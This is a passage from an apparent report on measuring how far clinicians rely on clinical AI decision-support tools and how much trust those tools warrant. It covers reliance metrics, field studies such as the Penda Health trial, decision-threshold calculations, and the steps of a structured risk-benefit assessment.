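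An average across many recommendations has the same weakness. Suppose two doctors each rate ten right and ten wrong recommendations from 1 to 7. The first gives every right recommendation a 6 and every wrong one a 2, while the second gives all 20 a 4. Both average 4, but only the first doctor's ratings distinguish right advice from wrong. A hospital can get a simple measure of calibration from the same answers by subtracting each doctor's average rating for wrong advice from their average for right advice, which gives 4 for the first doctor and 0 for the second.

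These scales also lack a pass mark, tied to patient harm, above which a clinician is fit to use a tool. A general scale probably could not have one, because the right amount of trust depends on the tool.

Few researchers have gone beyond self-report. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians and AI working together, published between January 2015 and October 2025. Only 57 of them (41%) measured trust:

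| Method | Studies, out of 57 |
|---|---|
| Self-report, such as rating scales | 41 |
| Interviews and other qualitative methods | 19 |
| Behaviour, such as how often clinicians overrode the AI | 17 |
| Calibration, such as whether trust matched the AI's correctness | 6 |

Some studies used several methods, so the rows add up to more than 57. Trust, confidence or willingness to use the AI went up in 28 of the 57 studies, but without a measure of calibration nobody can tell whether the extra trust was deserved. Strong and colleagues also conclude that the methods vary too much to show how far, or in which direction, clinicians' behaviour departs from what they say. They recommend combining trust ratings, behaviour and calibration in the same evaluation.

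### Measures of reliance

Most behavioural measures need a set of cases for which the hospital knows the right answer. The table lists the main ones.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Over-reliance rate | wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations |
| Under-reliance rate | right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations |
| Switch rate | answers changed to the tool's answer ÷ first answers that differed from the tool's |
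| Weight of advice | (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (tool's estimate − first estimate) |
| Discrimination (d′) | z(share of right recommendations accepted) − z(share of wrong recommendations accepted) |
| Bias (c) | −½ × [z(share of right recommendations accepted) + z(share of wrong recommendations accepted)] |

The over-reliance and under-reliance rates are the easiest to collect, because clinicians only have to accept or reject each recommendation. But these rates do not show whether the tool influenced anyone, since a doctor who would have made the same mistake alone still counts as over-reliant.

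The switch rate addresses this problem because clinicians give an answer both before and after they see the advice. It is best calculated separately for right and wrong advice. Suppose a doctor's first answer differs from the tool's in 40 cases, and the tool is right in 30 of them. The doctor switches in 18 of those 30 cases, and in 4 of the 10 where the tool is wrong. The overall switch rate is 55% (22 of 40), but the useful figures are 60% for right advice and 40% for wrong advice. The drawback is that committing to a first answer can itself change behaviour.

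Weight of advice applies to numerical estimates rather than yes-or-no answers. If a doctor puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 20%, the tool says 60% and the doctor settles on 30%, the weight is (30 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the tool, and 1 means the doctor adopted its figure. The weight can't be calculated when the doctor's first estimate matches the tool's. It also doesn't show whether the doctor was right to change the estimate, so the hospital again has to look at good and bad advice separately.

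Discrimination and bias come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. In the formulas, z (NORM.S.INV in a spreadsheet) converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0, while someone who accepts 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice has a d′ of about 2. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting it. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, analysts who score individuals usually add half a case to the number accepted and one case to the total.

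### A worked example with 68 nurses and doctors

Choudhury and colleagues recruited 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians through a paid online panel in August and September 2025. Each participant reviewed 21 short, invented primary-care cases. For each case, they saw a language model's diagnosis and recommendation, accepted or rejected the recommendation, and rated how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether the recommendation was correct, and gained or lost 10 points. The two sets of cases each had 10 correct recommendations and 11 that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

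| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 568 | 112 | 680 |
| Wrong recommendations | 374 | 374 | 748 |

Participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 50%, and rejected 112 of the 680 right ones, an under-reliance rate of about 16%. They therefore accepted 83.5% of the right recommendations. Since z(0.835) is 0.98 and z(0.5) is 0, discrimination is about 0.98 and bias is −½ × (0.98 + 0), or −0.49, which indicates a clear tendency to accept recommendations.

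A d′ of 0.98 is modest. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, it corresponds to an AUROC of 0.75, which means that participants given one right and one wrong recommendation would rate the right one as more acceptable about three times in four.

Participants made most of their mistakes because they could not tell good advice from bad. Their lean towards accepting advice explains little of the result. They made the correct decision in 942 of 1,428 cases, or 66%. In a test where 52% of the advice is wrong and both kinds of mistake lose 10 points, the best policy is to lean very slightly towards rejecting. With that lean and the same ability to tell good advice from bad, they would have been right about 69% of the time.

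This is why a hospital should not judge training by the over-reliance rate alone. Suppose a course made these participants more suspicious but no better at spotting errors, so that bias rose from −0.49 to 0. Their over-reliance rate would fall from 50% to 31%, which looks like a success, but their under-reliance rate would rise from 16% to 31%.

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their trust an average of 0.77 points lower for wrong advice than for right advice (95% interval 0.51 to 1.04), so their trust was somewhat calibrated. It is less clear that they acted against their own trust. They may have accepted only the wrong recommendations they found convincing, and the researchers did not test whether individual participants rejected the advice they rated low. The accept-or-reject question also came before the trust questions on the screen, so participants may have given some ratings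 to justify a decision they had already made.

The study is a pilot, and several features limit what it shows about real clinics:

- More than half of the advice was wrong, so the over-reliance rate could well be higher with a more accurate tool that people check less.
- One set of cases had a limit of 45 seconds, and 50 decisions in it are missing. The researchers counted these as rejections. Without them, over-reliance is 52% and under-reliance 13%, while discrimination rises to 1.08 and the lean towards accepting grows to −0.58.
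- Nurses made up 87% of the sample, and diagnosing and prescribing are not usually their job. Nobody checked that participants really were nurses or doctors.
- A language model drafted the cases with a 2010 textbook as its reference, and a single physician reviewed them.
- Participants risked points and not patients, so by the 1995 definition they had little reason to trust or distrust anything.

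The totals also pool results from 68 people. If some accepted nearly everything and others rejected nearly everything, the pooled d′ would understate how well a typical participant could tell right from wrong. A hospital that runs such a test should calculate d′ for each person where it has enough cases.

The order of the cases probably matters too. When a participant rated their trust in one recommendation a point higher, they tended to rate the next about 0.27 points higher. This may reflect a lasting impression of the tool or just a habit of choosing high or low numbers. The study's data cannot separate these explanations because every participant with the same set saw the cases in the same order. Shuffling the order for each person would at least stop an early run of good advice from affecting everyone's answers to the same later cases.

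### How trust varies with the task

Clinicians do not have one level of trust in AI that a questionnaire could find. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, asked 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, whether they would trust AI recommendations for four kinds of patient:

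| Patient | Would trust AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 75% | 63% to 85% |
| Deteriorating, on a ward | 47% | 35% to 60% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 44% | 32% to 57% |
| Undiagnosed, in the emergency department | 44% | 32% to 57% |

The gap between stable patients and the other three groups is too large to be chance, but those three do not differ reliably from one another. A survey with only the question "Do you trust AI?" would have produced an intermediate figure that describes none of these situations. Participants in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues likewise gave ratings about half a point lower in cases they found difficult. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic, who said they would trust a model for low-risk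 work such as screening patients before an interview.

The interviews at Emory complicate one reading of these results, that clinicians trust AI less when more is at stake. Darla and colleagues took three physicians and two other clinicians through a case of septic shock. The five were sceptical of AI for routine steps, such as the first fluids and antibiotics, but more open to it for harder choices, such as which drug to use to raise the blood pressure. Perhaps they saw no need for help with a decision that a protocol already covers. Five people are too few to settle the matter, but usefulness and trust are easy to confuse in a survey.

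The Emory survey was also hypothetical. It named no product, and 61% of respondents had never used AI in their practice. Their answers are a fair guide to where staff will resist a new tool, but they aren't evidence that AI is less reliable in intensive care, where patients have more monitoring and a model may have more data. To learn whether intensive-care staff trust a particular tool too little, a hospital would have to compare their ratings with the tool's results on its own intensive-care patients.

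### Tracking reliance in routine use

Once a tool is in use, its software can record what clinicians do with its advice, without a questionnaire or test. The best-described example is AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the tool, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the record as the clinician types and return a colour. Green means no concern, yellow is an optional warning, and red is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge but may then ignore. If the clinician changes the record, the model checks it again and returns a new colour.

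Penda's main measure of reliance was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response on any part of the visit was still red. Half of the clinicians in each clinic got the tool, and for the other half it ran silently, in "shadow mode". In the first weeks the rate was 35 to 40% among clinicians who saw the alerts and about the same among those who didn't, so the alerts were making hardly any difference. Without the shadow group, the rate would have suggested that clinicians were acting on most alerts. A hospital can get this baseline from its own patients by running a tool silently before launch.

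Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among users and stayed at 40% in the shadow group. Part of the fall came from clinicians who triggered fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the model's first response was red went from 45% to 35% among users, and stayed between 45 and 50% in the shadow group. To isolate reliance, a hospital could calculate what share of the red alerts shown to clinicians led to a change.

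A high left-in-red rate does not prove distrust. Korom and colleagues point out that clinicians may have missed an alert, left it unread or decided against it. When Penda's staff watched clinicians at work, they found that the tool's responses often arrived too late to be useful. Some clinicians also wrote up the visit after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. More persuasion would not have fixed either problem. All 36 users who answered an anonymous survey said that the tool improved their care, so the survey alone would have given Penda little reason to look further.

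A low rate doesn't prove good judgement either, because it shows only that few visits ended with the diagnosis in red. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits without knowing which group they came from. They found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the diagnosis was left in red, compared with 21% where it was left in green. The colours were informative, but more than half of the diagnoses left in red had no serious error in the physicians' view. By the end of the study, the tenth of users with the lowest rates left no visits in red. Some of them may have been excellent clinicians, and others may have been changing correct diagnoses to make the pop-up go away. Ranking staff by this rate encourages such changes as well as good practice.

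Users made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the shadow group, according to the same physicians. That suggests the extra reliance did more good than harm. But the physicians judged only what clinicians had written down, and they often disagreed with each other about whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

In a later randomised trial at Penda, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues examined whether clinicians were right to follow the advice (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and what clinicians did about them. It rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42.

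| What the clinician did with the advice | Share of 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 19.5% |
| Followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Did not follow it | 23.2% |

The panel considered 716 of these decisions (71.6%) unjustified. Clinicians followed the advice fully or not at all in only 427 decisions, so at least 289 of the unjustified decisions must have involved partial following. Partial following was the most common response in these clinics, and a simple accept-or-reject measure cannot record it.

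The published totals also put the under-reliance rate between 16% and 25%, without counting advice that clinicians followed only in part. Clinicians did not follow the advice in 232 cases. At most 82 of those can have involved advice that the panel rated neutral or worse, so clinicians did not follow at least 150 of the 918 good recommendations. This under-reliance did not obviously harm patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, and after adjustment the trial found no reliable difference.

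Over-reliance is much harder to measure from routine records. Only 42 of the 1,000 alerts contained bad advice, so if clinicians had followed half of those 42, the 95% interval for the over-reliance rate would run from 36% to 64%. The better the tool, the more alerts experts have to review to find enough errors. Routine records are therefore a good source for measuring under-reliance, but a hospital will usually learn more about over-reliance from a practice session with planted errors.

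## Calculating how much trust a tool warrants

Over-reliance rates measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice, but following wrong advice is not always poor judgement. A doctor who follows a tool that is right 99% of the time will occasionally make a mistake because of it, but may still do better than if they ignored it. How much trust the tool warrants depends on how often it is right, how much good and harm its advice does, and how well the clinician can spot its mistakes.

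### The basic rule

The simplest version of the calculation has three quantities:

- p is the probability that the advice is right.
- B is the benefit of following right advice.
- H is the harm of following wrong advice.

B and H compare following the advice with what the clinician would have done without it, so ignoring the advice is worth 0. Following it is worth pB − (1 − p)H on average. That is more than 0 when pB > (1 − p)H, and adding pH to both sides gives the rule:

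follow the advice if p > H ÷ (B + H)

Suppose a tool recommends changes to drug doses, and a wrong change does nine times as much harm as a right change does good. With B = 1 and H = 9, the threshold is 9 ÷ 10, or 0.90. If the tool is right 95% of the time, following it is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50 per recommendation. At 88%, following it is worth −0.20, so doctors should ignore the tool. Only the ratio of H to B affects the threshold, so the hospital doesn't have to put a value on each separately.

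The threshold can also be very low. When a sepsis alarm sounds, a nurse examines the patient. A false alarm takes up a few minutes, but a true one may save a life. If a true alarm does nine times as much good as a false one does harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 0.10. The alert whose alarms are right 16% of the time is therefore worth following, even though the dosing tool that is right 88% of the time is not.

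B includes only what the advice adds, so even a correct alarm may bring almost no benefit if the patient's doctor has already ordered a lactate test.

### When checking is worth the trouble

Clinicians can also check the advice before deciding. Suppose that checking costs C, and that the clinician then rejects a share q of the wrong advice and a share r of the right advice. The average value is:

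pB(1 − r) − (1 − p)(1 − q)H − C

For the dosing tool at p = 0.95, let each check subtract a tenth of the value of a right recommendation (C = 0.1). A doctor who catches half the wrong recommendations and never rejects a right one (q = 0.5, r = 0) then gets 0.95 − 0.225 − 0.1 = 0.625, which is better than the 0.50 from following the tool unchecked.

Real clinicians also reject good advice. In a test by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses and doctors rejected half of the wrong recommendations and 16.5% of the right ones. With r = 0.165, the value of checking falls to about 0.47, and patients would be better off if the doctor followed every recommendation without checking it.

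Checking beats following unchecked when the harm it prevents exceeds the benefit it loses plus its cost, or (1 − p)qH > prB + C. The better the tool, the harder this is to achieve:

| p | Follow unchecked | Check, r = 0 | Check, r = 0.165 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −1.00 | −0.20 | −0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

For a clinician with r = 0.165, the best policy is to ignore the tool when p is below about 0.86, check it when p is between 0.86 and 0.94, and follow it without checking above 0.94. At p = 0.99, checking isn't worthwhile even for someone who never rejects good advice.

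These cut-offs depend on invented values of B, H and C, and on q and r from a pilot study in which most of the advice was wrong. A hospital would have to measure its own values. It can estimate p in a silent run, q and r in a practice session with planted errors, and C by timing the checks.

### How understanding changes the result

Clinicians' understanding of the tool affects the calculation through q and r. For the dosing tool at p = 0.95, each percentage point added to q gains 0.0045, and each point added to r loses 0.0095. A course therefore makes things worse unless it raises q by more than two points for every point it adds to r. General warnings about AI may well not achieve this. A course that only made the pilot's clinicians more suspicious, so that they rejected 69% of wrong advice and 31% of right advice, would lower the value of checking from 0.47 to 0.42.

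A doctor who knows a specific limit of the tool can do much better. Suppose that 10 of every 100 recommendations are for patients with poor kidney function, and that 4 of those 10 are wrong, compared with 1 of the other 90. A doctor who knows this and rejects those 10 recommendations catches 4 of the 5 errors (q = 0.8) and loses 6 of the 95 right recommendations (r = 0.06). The value is 0.80, minus a little for the time it takes to glance at the kidney test. That is well above the 0.625 for the careful doctor who checked everything. The gain depends on the limit being as easy to see as a kidney result.

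### The treatment threshold and net benefit

*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the basic rule to a 1975 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which Pauker and Kassirer asked how likely a disease must be before treating it is better than leaving it alone. In their model, p is the probability that the patient has the disease, B is the gain from treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

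For an AI tool, p is the probability that the advice is right, which for an alarm is its positive predictive value. Researchers apply the same idea to whole groups of patients with a measure called net benefit. *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning for post-transplant hepatocellular carcinoma*, a study of liver transplant patients, gives the formula:

net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)

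Here n is the number of patients. The last fraction equals H ÷ B, so net benefit is the value of following every alarm, averaged over all patients and measured in true positives. The invented sepsis alert gives 18 true and 98 false alarms per 1,000 patients. At a 10% threshold, each false alarm counts as one-ninth of a true one, so the net benefit is 18 − 98 ÷ 9, or about 7 per 1,000. This is the same as for an alert that found 7 patients with sepsis and raised no false alarms. Treating every patient as if the alarm had gone off would score −89 per 1,000, and having no alert scores 0.

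The same sum, with the rates measured at Mass General Brigham and by Wong and colleagues, gives these approximate results for Epic's second sepsis model:

| Setting | Net benefit per 1,000, 10% threshold | Net benefit per 1,000, 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mass General Brigham | 3 | −23 |
| University of Michigan | 6 | −16 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 26 | 11 |
| Emory Healthcare | 14 | 5 |
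| MetroHealth | 6 | 0 |

The alert is useful at all five health systems for staff who would accept nine false alarms to find one case of sepsis. For staff who would accept only four, it does more harm than good at two of the five. The alert does best at Oregon, partly because more patients there have sepsis. All the figures are probably too favourable, because they count cases that doctors already suspected as if the alert had found them, and count each patient only once.

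A hospital should separately calculate how much trust the absence of an alarm warrants. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) argues that clinicians are reassured when there is no alert, regardless of how often the tool misses cases. It offers a thought experiment and no data, but the idea is consistent with the cancers that breast-screening readers overlooked when using AI. In the invented example, 884 patients have no alarm and 2 of them have sepsis, so "no alarm" is right 99.8% of the time. If a nurse skips an examination she would otherwise have done for each of these patients, she avoids 882 needless examinations and misses 2 cases. Skipping is worthwhile only if a missed case is less than 441 times as bad as a needless examination, and many nurses would say it is worse than that.

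### Following too often and following in the wrong cases

Researchers usually call reliance appropriate when a person follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this definition mixes up two problems. A person may misjudge how often the tool is right, or may be unable to tell in which cases it is right. The framework separates these problems by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same cases.

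Their measure covers only cases in which the person's own answer differs from the tool's. Take the doctor in the earlier switch-rate example, who disagreed with the tool in 40 cases and switched in 18 of the 30 where it was right and 4 of the 10 where it was wrong. If these were yes-or-no questions, the doctor's own answer was right in those 10 cases, so the doctor ends up with 18 + 6 = 24 correct answers. Guo and colleagues would compare this with three other scores:

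| Decision-maker | Correct answers, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Always follows whichever of the two is right more often (here, the tool) | 30 |
| Follows the tool in exactly the right cases | 40 |
| Follows the tool 22 times, as the doctor did, but in the best 22 cases | 32 |
| The doctor | 24 |

The doctor gets 16 fewer answers right than the ideal. Guo and colleagues call eight of these reliance loss, because even a perfect judge of when to follow the tool could get only 32 right by following it 22 times. The other eight are discrimination loss, which comes from following the tool in the wrong cases. The doctor would also have done better by always following the tool.

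Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed it too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly, far less than following it on the wrong questions did. In another experiment, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and the AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions.

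None of the three experiments was medical. The ideal score is also hard to estimate, because it depends on how much one could learn about each case from the available information. In the doctor's example, a score of 40 assumes that the chart always contains enough to tell who is right, which is unlikely. A rough estimate is still useful to a hospital. Telling staff how accurate the tool is may be enough if reliance loss is large, but if the larger problem is discrimination loss, they need help to recognise the cases it gets wrong.

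### Marking where a tool meets a safety target

A tool can be reliable enough to follow for some patients and not for others. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, present a method called SA-ROC (Safety-Aware Receiver Operating Characteristic) for finding out which. It works for any tool that gives each patient a risk score:

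1. Clinicians set two targets, the lowest acceptable positive predictive value for acting on a high score and the lowest acceptable negative predictive value for acting on a low one. (Negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who do not have the disease.)
2. The method goes through past cases with known outcomes and finds the widest range of high scores and the widest range of low scores that meet the targets.
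3. The tool may act alone on patients in those two ranges. A clinician reviews everyone in between, in what Kim and colleagues call the grey zone.

They tried it on 1,000 past mammography cases with two FDA-cleared products. The first had the better AUROC, 0.928 against 0.882. But when they allowed no missed cancers, the second product cleared 290 women and the first only 167. A hospital that wanted to spare radiologists the clearly normal scans would have bought the wrong product if it had compared only AUROCs.

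The radiologists were least accurate on the scans the AI could safely clear, because they flagged many healthy women as suspicious. This is a high r in the checking formula, and it suggests that some of these women would be better off without the human check. However, when the target was 100%, this group by design contained no cancers, so the only mistake a radiologist could make was a false alarm.

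The targets are easy to misread. Even with no missed cancers among 290 women, the true miss rate could be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, and choosing the cut-off on the same cases makes the result look better than it is. If 1% of women have cancer, a tool that cleared everyone would meet a 99% target. The target also applies to the average across a range of scores. Suppose a hospital clears 1,000 women whose scores fall in that range and 10 of them have cancer, which just meets a 99% target. If all 10 are among the 100 women with the highest scores, "clear" is right for only 90% of those 100, and the basic rule would send them to a radiologist. A hospital should therefore check the scores next to the cut-off separately.

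Kim and colleagues acknowledge that cut-offs near 100% depend on very few cases and that nobody has tested how clinicians behave when software labels a case safe.

### Rare and very serious errors

Testing can miss a rare, severe error that makes a tool harmful on average. Suppose the dosing tool, which is worth 0.50 per recommendation, also makes a mistake once in every 10,000 recommendations, and each such mistake does 10,000 units of harm. This lowers the tool's average value by 1 unit per recommendation, to −0.50. A silent run of 1,000 cases has less than a 10% chance of including such an error, so the hospital would probably start using the tool without knowing about it.

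Accuracy scores are a poor guide to how much trust a tool warrants because they count every error equally. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) argues that safety also depends on whether a mistake could change treatment, whether it contradicts the evidence and how confidently the model presents it. It also cites a test of 1,000 medical questions on which language models did poorly on safety even when they were about as accurate as doctors.

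Errors can also be concentrated where they do the most harm. *The threshold model revisited* treats this as a separate case, in which the probabilities and the values are not independent. For example, H might be 1 for 90 patients and 81 for 10 very sick ones, which averages 9. If 2 of the tool's 5 errors are among the very sick, the total harm is 3 + 162 = 165, not the 45 predicted from the average. The benefit from the 95 right recommendations is 95, so the tool does more harm than good, although the basic rule with average values would have approved it.

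Expected value still works in these cases if the inputs are right, but a hospital has no good way to estimate those inputs for very rare errors. It is usually safer to make disastrous errors impossible, for instance with pharmacy software that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum. The hospital then has to judge only the remaining errors, which happen often enough to be counted.

### New kinds of patient

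The rule requires a value of p for the individual patient, and the tool's published accuracy may be a poor estimate of it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model in which AUROCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Local data help, but a hospital needs many cases to judge whether p is above the threshold. If the dosing tool is right in 95 of 100 local cases, the 95% interval for p runs from 89% to 98%, which includes the 90% threshold. If it is right in 950 of 1,000, the interval runs from 93% to 96%, and the hospital can be fairly confident that the tool is worth following.

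The basic rule uses the best estimate of p, not the bottom of the interval, so it would favour starting after 100 cases. But a hospital can usually wait and collect more data, and it should do so when a mistake would do serious harm and waiting would do little.

The hospital cannot calculate an interval for a kind of patient the tool has never been used on, such as children when all the earlier patients were adults. The overall figure of 95% is not evidence about these patients. The hospital can run the tool silently on them first, or tell staff to ignore it for them.

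### Whose values count

People can agree on how accurate a tool is and still disagree about whether to follow it. The dosing tool's threshold is 0.80 with H = 4 and 0.95 with H = 19, so if the tool is right 92% of the time, it meets the threshold for a doctor who sets H at 4 but not for one who sets it at 19. *Development and validation of a sepsis diagnostic scoring model for neonates* describes the threshold as a preference, and clinicians who worry more about missed sepsis choose a lower one.

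The benefits and harms also affect different people. A missed case harms the patient, false alarms take up the nurse's time, and the hospital pays for both. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* notes that harms can be medical, financial, psychological or social, and can include lost opportunities. A formula can't determine how to weigh a patient's fear after a false alarm against an hour of a nurse's time.

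The calculation can show whether the disagreement matters. The invented sepsis alert raises 98 false alarms for 18 true ones, so it has a positive net benefit for anyone who would accept at least 5.4 false alarms to find one case. If the doctors would accept 20, the nurses 10 and the patients' representatives 50, they don't need to agree on a number. If the nurses would accept only 4, the hospital has a real conflict. It could try to reduce the work each false alarm causes, for example by asking for a quick look at the patient first and a full examination only if something seems wrong.

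Kim and colleagues suggest that experts should agree on standard safety targets, partly because products are hard to compare when every hospital sets its own. Standard targets would help regulators and buyers, but they could be wrong for a hospital with unusual patients or staffing.

### Errors that clinician and model share

A clinician can catch a tool's mistake only if they don't make the same mistake themselves. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that hospitals measure how much a clinician's mistakes overlap with a language model's before they start using the model. The clinician records a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer, the model gets the same information, and evaluators score both against a reference standard.

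In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician is therefore wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71%, of cases. The example's 1.5% is 2.1 times that.

This overlap limits q. A clinician working alone is also wrong in 15 of the 75 cases the model gets wrong. Even a clinician who never deferred to the model would be right in only 60 of those 75, so q could hardly exceed 80%. If the clinician's and the model's errors were independent, the limit would be about 90%. Seeing the model's answer first can lower q further, because some clinicians who would have been right will change their minds.

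Clinicians and AI tools are likely to make some of the same errors because some cases are hard for both. Amoei and colleagues cite research in which breast lesions that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI. Models can also repeat a clinician's errors, as in the experiments by Lopez and colleagues. Amoei and colleagues describe a trial in which the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, but in only 3% when it answered first.

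The audit is sound, but the pass mark Amoei and colleagues suggest is impractical. They would reject a tool if the number of cases that both it and the clinician get wrong were more than 1.2 times what independent errors would predict. By their calculation, a clinician and tool with fully independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could judge 20,000 cases by hand. A smaller audit is still worth doing to find the kinds of case that both get wrong, which the hospital can then send to a specialist. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such an audit for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model.

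### A tool that is more accurate than its checker

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has a language model act as a panel of doctors who ask questions, order tests and revise their diagnosis step by step. Microsoft published the system's results in *Science* in October 2026. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations, in which another language model held the case file and revealed only what the doctor or the AI asked for.

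| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with textbooks and online references | Doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and doctors 47%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

If a doctor accepted the system's diagnosis only when it matched their own, the final diagnosis would be right in 36% of the complex cases. Checking can still help if doctors recognise a correct diagnosis more easily than they think of one, which is plausible, but the margin is small. If the doctor rejects half of the system's wrong diagnoses and then finds the right one in 36% of those cases, that adds 0.17 × 0.5 × 0.36, or about 3 correct diagnoses per 100 patients. Rejecting 4% of the system's correct diagnoses would cancel out this gain.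 On the emergency cases that limit is about 6%, well below the 16.5% in the pilot study.

This is a strong argument against assuming that a human check always makes a tool safer, but it doesn't show that hospitals should drop the check. The sum above counts only correct diagnoses, and rejecting a wrong one can prevent a dangerous treatment even if the doctor has no better answer. The doctors in the study were generalists working alone, and a specialist might have a much higher q and a lower r. The cases were simulated, so the study didn't measure patients' outcomes. The 83% figure comes from famously confusing cases, so it can't be used as p for a hospital's own patients.

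Evidence from real patients is starting to appear. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments that included real emergency department cases. Microsoft's next study, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, will test how well its system sorts patients in the emergency waiting room by urgency, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Until a tool has such results, a hospital can measure whether its doctors' checks raise or lower the tool's accuracy, and keep the checks where they help or where a wrong treatment could do serious harm.

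### Whether trust is a bet at all

Some people will object that this calculation wrongly treats trust as a bet on outcomes. A patient who trusts a surgeon expects honesty and care as well as a good success rate, and would feel betrayed if the surgeon lied, even if the operation went well. Software has no goodwill and cannot betray anyone. On this view, a calculation can show when to rely on a tool, but calling the result "trust" misuses the word and may lead people to treat software as a colleague who takes responsibility.

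The objection holds for trust between people, but trusting a tool can simply mean being willing to rely on it, and whether that is justified depends on the likely outcomes. The formula estimates how much reliance the tool warrants, not what clinicians feel or ought to feel about it.

Trust in people still matters because people supply the numbers. If a company hides failures or changes its model without notice, the hospital's value of p may be wrong even if staff calculated it carefully. The expected value also doesn't include who will explain a mistake to the patient and answer for it. A hospital could reasonably refuse a tool with a positive expected value if nobody would accept that responsibility.

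## Carrying out a structured risk-benefit assessment

A hospital rarely has every number it needs to calculate a tool's benefit and harm. It may know from a silent run how often a sepsis alert misses a patient, but not how often a nurse will feel reassured because the alert did not fire. A structured assessment sets out the measurements, estimates and guesses in a fixed order, so others can tell them apart and challenge them.

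### Intended use and current care

The team first writes down who will use the tool, on which patients and for what purpose. For the invented sepsis alert, the statement could be: "When an alarm sounds on an adult ward, a nurse examines the patient within 30 minutes. Staff do not use the alert to rule out sepsis, or as the only reason to give antibiotics." The team should list any likely use outside this statement as a hazard, such as using the alert on a 15-year-old.

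The team then describes the care patients get without the tool, because otherwise it would credit the alert with work that staff already do. Nurses on these wards take observations every few hours, and doctors recognise some patients with sepsis before any software would.

### Benefits and their evidence

The assessment should give the size of each benefit and the source of that figure. In the invented example, the alert flags 18 of the 20 patients with sepsis in every 1,000 admissions. If the records show that doctors had already ordered tests or treatment for 12 of those 18 before the alert would have sounded, at most 6 patients could get earlier treatment because of it. If nurses respond in time to half of those 6 alerts, 3 patients will be treated earlier.

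The 6 comes from the hospital's records, while the 3 depends on a guess about behaviour, so the team should label them differently. The team can replace the guess with a measurement from a practice session or a pilot.

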